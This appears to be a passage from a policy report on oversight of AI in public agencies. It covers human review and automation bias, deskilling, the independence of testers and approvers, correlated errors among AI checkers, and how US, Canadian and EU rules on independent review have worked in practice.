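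However, officials elsewhere almost always agree with their tools. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia depart only 3.2% of the time from RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. It is hard to believe that officials using careful, independent judgment would agree with any tool 97% of the time, though this doesn't prove automation bias, since a rating can be reasonable even if the person never reoffends.

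### The arithmetic of attention

Even a reviewer with no automation bias may lack the time to find errors. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and the AI gets 1% of them wrong, the reviewer sees an average of two errors a day, among 198 correct outputs that look just as plausible. About one day in seven will have no errors.

A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, or less than two after 90 minutes of breaks, meetings and email. In the staging plan for the benefits agency, an adjudicator who decides 50 claims a week spends about 48 minutes on each, so giving all 200 cases that much attention would take 20 adjudicators. In two minutes, a reviewer can read a summary and notice an odd figure, but cannot call the employer or read the file the AI took it from.

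Suppose this reviewer still catches half of the errors, so one a day gets through, or about 250 a year. But the reviewer will also overturn some correct outputs. If this happens to 1% of them, the reviewer adds two errors a day while removing one, and the office ends up with three errors a day instead of two. The reviewer reduces the total only by overturning fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs. Gosciak's caseworkers rejected correct suggestions far more often than that.

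If a weaker AI gets 8% of cases wrong, the reviewer meets 16 errors a day, removes eight and adds about two. Reviewing everything is therefore most useful when the AI is poor, and may do harm once it is good. Some errors are also more serious than others, so an agency can do better by choosing what people review. If 40 of the 200 outputs would deny someone a benefit and the reviewer checks only those, each gets almost ten minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the studies with that arrangement may have differed in other ways too.

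### Loss of skill

The human decision-maker is also the agency's fallback if it has to switch the AI off. That works only if staff can still do the job without the AI.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study at four Polish centers that looked only at procedures 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

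The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial. Once a center has AI, doctors may use it more for some kinds of patient than others, which may change the mix of patients they examine without it. The study adjusted for some differences but cannot rule this out.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill when doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, which was not a significant difference. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had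 AI, but after the removal it was not significantly different from where it started, so the trial found no lasting gain in skill either.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial had only six experienced doctors, and its confidence interval for them includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some skill loss seems plausible, but nobody yet knows how large it is or how quickly skills return with practice. Neither study covers people who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it.

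Even a modest loss of unaided accuracy would matter to a benefits agency during an outage. If staff who once got 8% of claims wrong now get 10% wrong without the AI, and 120 adjudicators decide 6,000 claims a week, a six-week outage would lead to about 720 extra mistakes, on top of a growing backlog. The agency would also struggle to notice the problem beforehand. To detect a rise from 8% to 10% reliably, its panel would have to check about 3,200 unaided claims from before the launch and another 3,200 from after it. At 100 claims a week, each set would take 32 weeks. This is a good reason to keep sending some claims through without AI, as the staging plan does, and to start measuring unaided accuracy before the launch.

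### When human review helps

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues, from the research of the time, that rules requiring human oversight have two flaws. First, people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases, so the rules do not protect anyone. Second, because the rules assume that people can, they make agencies feel safe adopting bad systems and let vendors and policymakers escape blame. If an agency wrongly refuses a claim, it can blame the caseworker who approved the refusal, even if that caseworker had only two minutes to check it.

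The second point still seems right, and laws that require a human overseer have become more common since. The first is too sweeping. Larimer's child protection teams, who had information that their tool lacked, appear to have made better decisions with the score than without it. It is also unfair to judge human oversight of AI against a perfect process. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe unemployment offices under such pressure during the pandemic that a claimant's result could depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Removing the AI from such an office would not give claimants careful human judgment. Human review can help under certain conditions, and an agency can check whether it has met them.

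**An independent first judgment.** Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged the case before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw its answer first. But when the first group could revise their verdicts after seeing the wrong answer, 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. The first group was also right less often when the AI was right, because they had judged without its help. The participants were members of the public, and professionals might hold to their views more firmly.

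This suggests that an agency should record the first judgment and send disagreements to someone else, instead of letting the same person reconsider. The simulated check of food-benefit cases works roughly this way. A full first judgment takes as long as deciding without AI, though, so the agency gains accuracy without saving time. The agency might require a first judgment only for denials and a random sample of other cases.

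An agency can test its reviewers by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It can build these test errors as Gosciak's experiment did, by having experts check a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question. Planting two a day among a reviewer's 200 daily cases takes about four minutes of the reviewer's time and yields 100 tests in ten working weeks. If the reviewer catches 50 of them, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show whether review is working. If reviewers catch too few, the agency has reason to reduce the caseload or stop relying on review.

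Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not which errors are planted, and software has to remove each one before it affects a claimant. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because if they are all obvious, the agency will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Even then, the agency can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

Giving reviewers more time per case should help them catch AI errors, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. The effort of disagreeing with the AI may matter as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Many systems let staff accept an output with one click but require a written reason to reject it. An agency could ask for a short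 reason in both cases, or show the source document next to the AI's claim so that checking is quick. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

A human decision-maker needs both the authority to refuse an algorithm's recommendation and a sound basis for refusing it. Dane County's commissioner was free to refuse and often did, but was no more accurate as a result. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm they were overriding. These judges seem to have made good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address is a poor predictor of misbehavior. In a separate study of sentencing, judges who departed from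 the algorithm tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants.

An agency that gives staff real authority to overrule the AI therefore has to check how they use it. It can have its panel decide a sample of overridden cases from scratch, without knowing which answer came from the AI, and count how often the override was right. If experienced staff's overrides are mostly right and new staff's are mostly wrong, the agency could let experienced staff overrule the AI alone and ask new staff to get a second opinion. If no one's overrides are right more often than chance, the agency has no evidence that its staff are protecting anyone from the AI's mistakes.

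## How separate should builders, testers and approvers be?

If caseworkers catch few of an AI system's mistakes, an agency has to rely more on the people who examine the system before launch. The system's developers are the cheapest examiners, since they already know how it works and where it failed during development. But they are likely to miss some of the worst faults, because they share the assumptions that caused those faults.

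Suppose a developer believes that every claimant has one employer at a time. The developer writes software that reads one employer from each file, and it passes all the developer's tests because every claimant in them has one employer. Someone from a benefits office would probably include a claimant with two part-time jobs among their first tests.

Deadlines and loyalty to the project add to the problem. By the time testing starts, a manager has usually promised a launch date, and the developers may have spent two years on the system. Even honest people can then skew the result by dropping an odd case as unrepresentative or reading an unclear answer as a pass.

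The best evidence comes from tools that predict violence or reoffending. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies that a tool's designers had co-written with independent studies. Predictive validity was about twice as high when the designers took part, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an assessment of another such tool. The gap could have innocent explanations, such as designers training users better or testing the tool on people like those they built it for. But an agency will use the tool without its designers and on its own population, so the independent studies are the better guide even if those explanations are right.

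Independent validation is often missing, though. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found 36 studies covering almost 600,000 people, but only 27 of the studies, covering about 178,000 people, were independent. Two of the tools, OASys and ORAS, had been validated only by their developers. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes a commercial tool whose lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. That review does not suggest misconduct and accepts that developers often do the early studies because they have the expertise.

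### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for verification and validation, IEEE 1012, that dates back to 1986. IEEE (2025) published the current edition, which covers hardware as well as software. An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), separates three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help to develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, or first check any shared tools for errors that could hide a fault.
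- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organization separate from the developers and the program's managers. They choose what to test, how and when, and they report to both groups at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that an organization outside development controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can divert the money to a project that is running late.

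A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. An outside firm with its own budget will still miss an error affecting claimants with two jobs if it reuses developer test files that omit such claimants. A skilled outsider may find the error but play it down if the project manager decides whether to renew the contract. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s review of Space Shuttle software, found partial independence at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The center's safety office reported to the center's director, not to the Shuttle program, but received some of its money from the program.

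IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each one:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | A separate organization | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | A separate organization that reports to the lead contractor | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | A separate organization that works beside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
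| Internal | Other staff at the developer's company | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that the project follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could cost lives or cause significant social or financial loss. A system that decides benefits for tens of thousands of households seems to meet that description. But an agency that accepts a vendor's own test report gets an internal check at best.

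### Aviation and banking

DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on aircraft software, counts a check as independent if a suitable tool or someone other than the item's author performs it. A colleague at the next desk can qualify. The guidance requires independence for more checks as the possible harm from a failure grows, and it requires that quality assurance staff have the authority to get faults corrected. These rules secure some technical independence, but the other two kinds depend on the company and its regulator.

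US bank regulators use the idea of "effective challenge". Their best-known statement of it was SR 11-7, which dates from 2011 and is still often cited as a model for governing AI. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

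The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get it changed. The last condition is a useful addition to IEEE's three kinds of independence, which ensure that reviewers can report freely but don't stop a manager from ignoring the report.

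The 2026 guidance, however, puts less weight on separation than SR 11-7, which advised that validation should generally be done by people who were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in the result. It still warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators, but says the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly right, since a separate team that does not understand the model will find few problems. But outsiders can check whether teams are separate much more easily than they can judge rigor. A public body has to convince claimants and courts as well as itself, so it has more reason than a bank to insist on separation.

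The new guidance would not help much with the AI that agencies are now buying. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and the OCC said they planned to ask for public input on AI. It is also unenforceable, since supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. An agency whose AI policy still refers to SR 11-7 should copy the requirements it wants into the policy itself.

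### Five roles

Drawing on these rules, an agency could divide the work on a high-stakes AI system among five roles:

| Role | Question to answer | What the role needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Is the system ready for testing? | Practice cases, but never the final test cases |
| Tester | How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Hidden cases with answers from an expert panel |
| Impact reviewer | Whom could it harm, and can they get a mistake corrected? | Access to claimants, frontline staff and the test results |
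| Accountable official | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Unedited reports from the tester and the impact reviewer |
| Operator | Is it safe to keep running today? | A way to stop it, and permission to use it |

The developer and the tester should be different teams, because a developer who can see the test cases can fit the system to them without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 test claims and keeps the best. If every version has a true error rate of 8%, the best one will typically show an error rate of about 6.4% by luck. If the agency's staff also get 8% of claims wrong, the model will look more accurate than they are when it is not.

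The official who runs the service that claimants depend on should accept the risk. The developer and the manager responsible for delivering the project should not, because they will have promised a launch and will not have to answer a claimant who goes without money. The official should not run the tests, because someone who wants a backlog cleared could choose easier cases. The tester should not decide whether a 6% error rate is acceptable, since that depends on the size of the backlog, the harm from each error and other things the test does not measure.

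The impact reviewer must not belong to the office that wants the system, because that office has a reason to play down the harm. OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI also calls for an independent reviewer. The operator needs to be able to stop the system without asking the developer or the official, since agreeing would mean admitting a mistake. Restarting it can require the official's approval, because a few hours without the AI usually do less harm than a few hours with a faulty one.

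Other roles can overlap. A small agency could put the tester and the impact reviewer in one team, as long as that team answers to neither the developer nor the project manager. Developers and operators should talk every day, because operators see new faults first. Two small agencies with similar caseloads could test each other's systems, so that each has a separate tester without hiring one.

### Twenty-seven programs

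Separate teams are much less useful if they make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli raised this problem with N-version programming, which takes a vote among separately written programs and depends on them failing independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the best-known test of that assumption.

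Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

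Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post. The actual number was 1,255. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

Using students from two universities did not provide much protection against shared faults. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, some students remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Students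 who filled in a questionnaire named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. A difficult part of a task probably leads different people into the same mistake.

The researchers acknowledged the experiment's limits. It used one fairly small problem, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. After supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Shape of Code notes that later experiments also found shared faults, though in varying proportions.

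### What a second reviewer adds

The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of the faults in a system. If their misses are independent, they both miss p² of the faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, they both miss p, which is p(1 − p) more. The correlation r measures how far the pair is from the first situation toward the second:

r = (joint miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

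Rearranging this gives the share of faults that gets past both reviewers:

joint miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so 55 out of 1,000 faults get through instead of 10.

| Each reviewer misses | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
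| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 7.2% | 12% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.51% | 1% |

Two weaker reviewers whose mistakes are independent can therefore catch more faults than two stronger reviewers whose mistakes overlap. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults independently will together miss 4%, while two who each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, will together miss 5.5%.

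Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If two reviewers each miss 1% of faults, a modest correlation of 0.2 between their errors means that both will miss the same fault about 21 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A vendor may claim that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, so they fail together once in a million. With a correlation of 0.2, they would fail together about once in 5,000 cases. The agency should ask how the vendor knows that the failures are independent.

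An agency can estimate r by planting errors, the same way it can test its caseworkers. Suppose it plants 200 errors and each of two reviewers misses 20. If their misses were independent, both reviewers would miss about two of the same errors. If they both miss 11 of the same errors, r is 0.5. The estimate is rough because it depends on a few cases, but it is good enough to show whether the second reviewer is worth paying for.

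### AI checking AI

AI makes extra reviews very cheap, so agencies will be tempted to use one AI system to check another. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) proposes a procedure for national statistical offices that use AI to develop new methods. A methodologist sets the targets, an AI assistant writes and runs the code, and an auditor compares the output with something the assistant did not produce. If the same tool builds both a method and its test, the same error can appear in both and cancel out, so a faulty method can appear to pass.

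Tam ranks auditors by independence. The weakest is a new session of the same AI, which can catch careless slips but has the same training and blind spots. An AI from a different provider or model family is stronger. The strongest check comes from outside AI, such as real data with known answers or a human reviewer who had no part in development. Tam requires at least a different provider or model family, arguing that this removes the blind spots of a single model.

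The ranking is sensible, but "removes" is too strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

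Changing providers made little difference. On the first set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies, and on the other set about 7 points more often. Accuracy mattered more. On the first set, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than an average pair. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. An agency may therefore not know how independent its two vendors are.

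These percentages describe how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r describes how often they are wrong together. Both matter to an agency that compares two models' answers and sends disagreements to a person. If both models are wrong on 2% of claims and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses errors on 1.2% of claims. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a claim, two wrong models always agree, so the comparison misses the errors on all 2%.

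Taking a majority vote among models does not reliably solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not show which one.

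Results from programming are more encouraging. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI coding tools the specification from the 1986 experiment. They ran the 48 programs that passed the 200-case screening on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared faults came from two of the fifteen conditions the programs had to check, where many computed the wrong circle around three points.

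Using a different coding tool helped a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% failed on exactly the same cases when one tool had written both, compared with 55% when different tools had. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. When the common mistake with circles affected two of the three programs, the vote was wrong.

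The same research shows a risk in using an AI to grade competing products. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Judges also underrated models better than themselves. An agency that compares vendors this way could reject the best product, so it should first check how the judge scores each product on claims that a panel has decided.

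Giving a reviewer different evidence will probably reduce correlated errors more than changing the model. Two AI systems given the same misread pay stub will reach the same wrong answer, whether or not the same company built them. Even a simple program can catch the error by checking the pay stub against the employer's payroll record.

### What separation costs

Outside testers take time to learn a system. IEEE accepts that an internal team can be the right choice when its knowledge of the software is worth more than an outsider's objectivity. Insiders probably have a larger advantage in knowledge with a benefits system, because many of the rules are unwritten and known only to experienced staff. An outside tester who doesn't know that a state treats seasonal workers differently may report correct decisions as errors, and the developers will then take the tester's other findings less seriously.

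Separation also slows the work. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the farther its independent checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. It still thought the checkers were worth having because they found errors and their presence made developers more careful. If a vendor updates its model every three months and an outside review takes four, each review will finish after the version it examined has been replaced.

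The Space Shuttle program checked its software in two layers. Each software contractor had an internal checking team, and NASA hired separate contractors to examine the most important parts, such as the software for ascent and descent. Similarly, a benefits agency could have testers work beside the developers to give quick feedback on every version, and have a separate team test the system, using cases hidden from the developers, before it moves to the next stage. Using both costs more than using either alone, so it makes sense for a system that recommends denials but perhaps not for one that sorts incoming mail.

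Separate reviewers who cannot examine the system itself may also end up checking only that the developers held the right meetings and completed the right forms. The National Academies warned that checking the development process without examining the product does not guarantee quality, although a full examination is usually too expensive. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to run some tests of their own, even if only on a few hundred cases.

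### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers such as Boeing do some of its approval work, with selected employees examining designs on the agency's behalf. There is a good case for this, because the makers know their aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to check everything itself. The system's safety record had also been excellent for years.

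The 737 MAX included new flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS contributed to two crashes, which killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), congressional investigators blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, representatives with conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

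The Department of Transportation OIG, which audits the FAA, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the way Boeing's delegated unit worked did not ensure adequate independence for its staff, who formally represented the FAA but worked for Boeing. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design. Under IEEE's definition of managerial independence, the representative's findings would have gone to Boeing and the FAA at the same time.

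A fully separate review might not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, so an FAA engineer could have made the same mistake as Boeing's engineers. A separate review would have removed the conflict of interest, but the FAA would also have needed to question the four-second assumption, for example by testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator.

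Public agencies that buy AI are in much the same position as the FAA, since the vendor understands the product better than they do. They can let the vendor run most of the tests, but they should choose the most important tests themselves and keep at least a few staff who understand the system's assumptions. Before accepting the risk, the official responsible for that decision could explain to the impact reviewer, without the vendor's help, what the system does when its main data source is wrong. If the official cannot, the agency is not ready to approve the system, even if the vendor's paperwork is complete.

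## What do independent reviews catch, and can they stop a system?

The official who approves an AI system may have reasons to overlook its faults, so some governments require someone else to examine it before a public body uses it. These governments differ in whom they choose as the reviewer and what happens if the reviewer finds a serious fault.

### What the rules require

In the United States, OMB requires federal agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

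1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the system for falling performance and unexpected harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
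7. Let users and the public give feedback, and take it into account.

The independent review is part of the impact assessment. The reviewer works for the agency but must be someone "who has not been involved in the development". The agency must pass the reviewer's comments to the official who accepts the risk. That official must sign the assessment but does not have to act on the comments. If a reviewer pointed out that the tests left out claimants who need an interpreter, the official could still sign without asking for new tests. The reviewer may also answer to the manager who runs the project, so the rule provides some of what IEEE calls technical independence, but no managerial or financial independence.

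An agency can also avoid some or all of the practices. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Finally, an official can exempt a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses from all seven practices by documenting that it is not high-impact because the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision.

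OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document the practices, and told them to discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply. This is a stronger safeguard than the independent review because the system has to stop unless someone shows it meets the requirements. However, each agency judges its own compliance. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably can't enforce it in court.

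Canada relies more on outside reviewers under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, though not the tax agency, and applies to systems they developed or bought after April 1, 2020, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department first answers a questionnaire that scores the project's impact from 1 (little) to 4 (very high). Projects that score 2 or higher need a peer review.

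Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, one expert is enough at levels 2 and 3, while level 4 requires at least two independent reports. Reviewers can come from universities, other government bodies, civil society or companies, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. The guide recommends choosing people from outside the department and allowing enough time for the review, for example one to three months. It warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems may look biased. That is a fair objection to two small agencies testing each other's systems, but adding a third would help, since no reviewer would then depend on the goodwill of the agency it was reviewing.

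Canadian reviewers begin by checking the questionnaire, because its score determines which safeguards apply. If the answers are wrong, reviewers should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. This check is useful, and OMB does not require it. But reviewers get access to the model only "where possible" and need not reproduce its results, so a system could pass review without any outsider having run it. The senior official responsible for the program then considers the reviewers' report before launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

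The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. The government added the timing requirement after experience with an earlier version. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had proposed that reviews take place before deployment.

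The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems used in many public decisions as high-risk, including decisions about who can receive benefits. The developers of most of these systems assess their own compliance, and an outside body must check only some kinds, such as certain biometric systems and many medical devices. A public authority must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system, but it can do this itself (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). It then notifies a national regulator, which can later order a dangerous system off the market.

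None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 for older systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems*. A city that installs a benefits model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, unless its design changes significantly.

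| | US federal agencies | Canada | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews | An agency employee who did not develop the system | At least one qualified expert, preferably from outside the department | Usually the developer and the public authority themselves |
| When | Before deployment | Before production | Before use, once the duties apply |
| What the public sees | Summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed use is not high-impact | The review or a summary of it | A summary of the authority's assessment, except for some police and migration uses |
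| Can the reviewer block the launch? | No | No | No, but a regulator can act later |

### What happened after the US deadline

Federal agencies were far from ready at the start of 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzed inventories in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and marked 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

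In April, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor said it had finished. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of service by retiring them or moving them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but according to its inventory, it had not completed the independent review and was still working on monitoring. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updates.

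Other agencies decided that some of their systems were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. The Department of Energy also waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it did not class that tool as high-impact.

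Some of these changes were probably right, since a general writing assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But relabeling a system takes much less work than reviewing it, and the agency that would have to do the review chooses the label. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across the government determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested the simpler test of whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. Her test would cover many harmless tools, but an outsider could check the answer.

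The proportions also vary too much for the agencies to be applying the same standard. Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its AI uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classed 2 of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Two is surprisingly low because OMB's definition specifically covers effects on human health, though the departments do different work and many of the health department's tools may be trivial.

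Some agencies decline the label on the grounds that a human makes the decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that Homeland Security does this and that its defense rests on a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has obtained records of the department's surveillance work, but the objection is sound because OMB's definition applies with or without human oversight.

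Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes an identity tool for travelers that the department downgraded without giving a reason, and whose safeguard information it deleted. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices do not apply, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. The rules may have stopped a weak system here, but ICE did not explain its decision, so other agencies cannot learn from it.

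The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive became public in October. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that waivers require no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's annual renewal and reporting requirements should continue to apply to waivers of its seven practices. They may not apply to waivers of the department's own bans.

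The clearest catch came in September, when the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, examined an AI pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers told the auditors the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and found that the agency's AI governance board had never met. The agency accepted all six recommendations, but an inspector general can only recommend. This one examined the agency's paperwork, so nobody outside the agency has shown whether the model flags the right loans.

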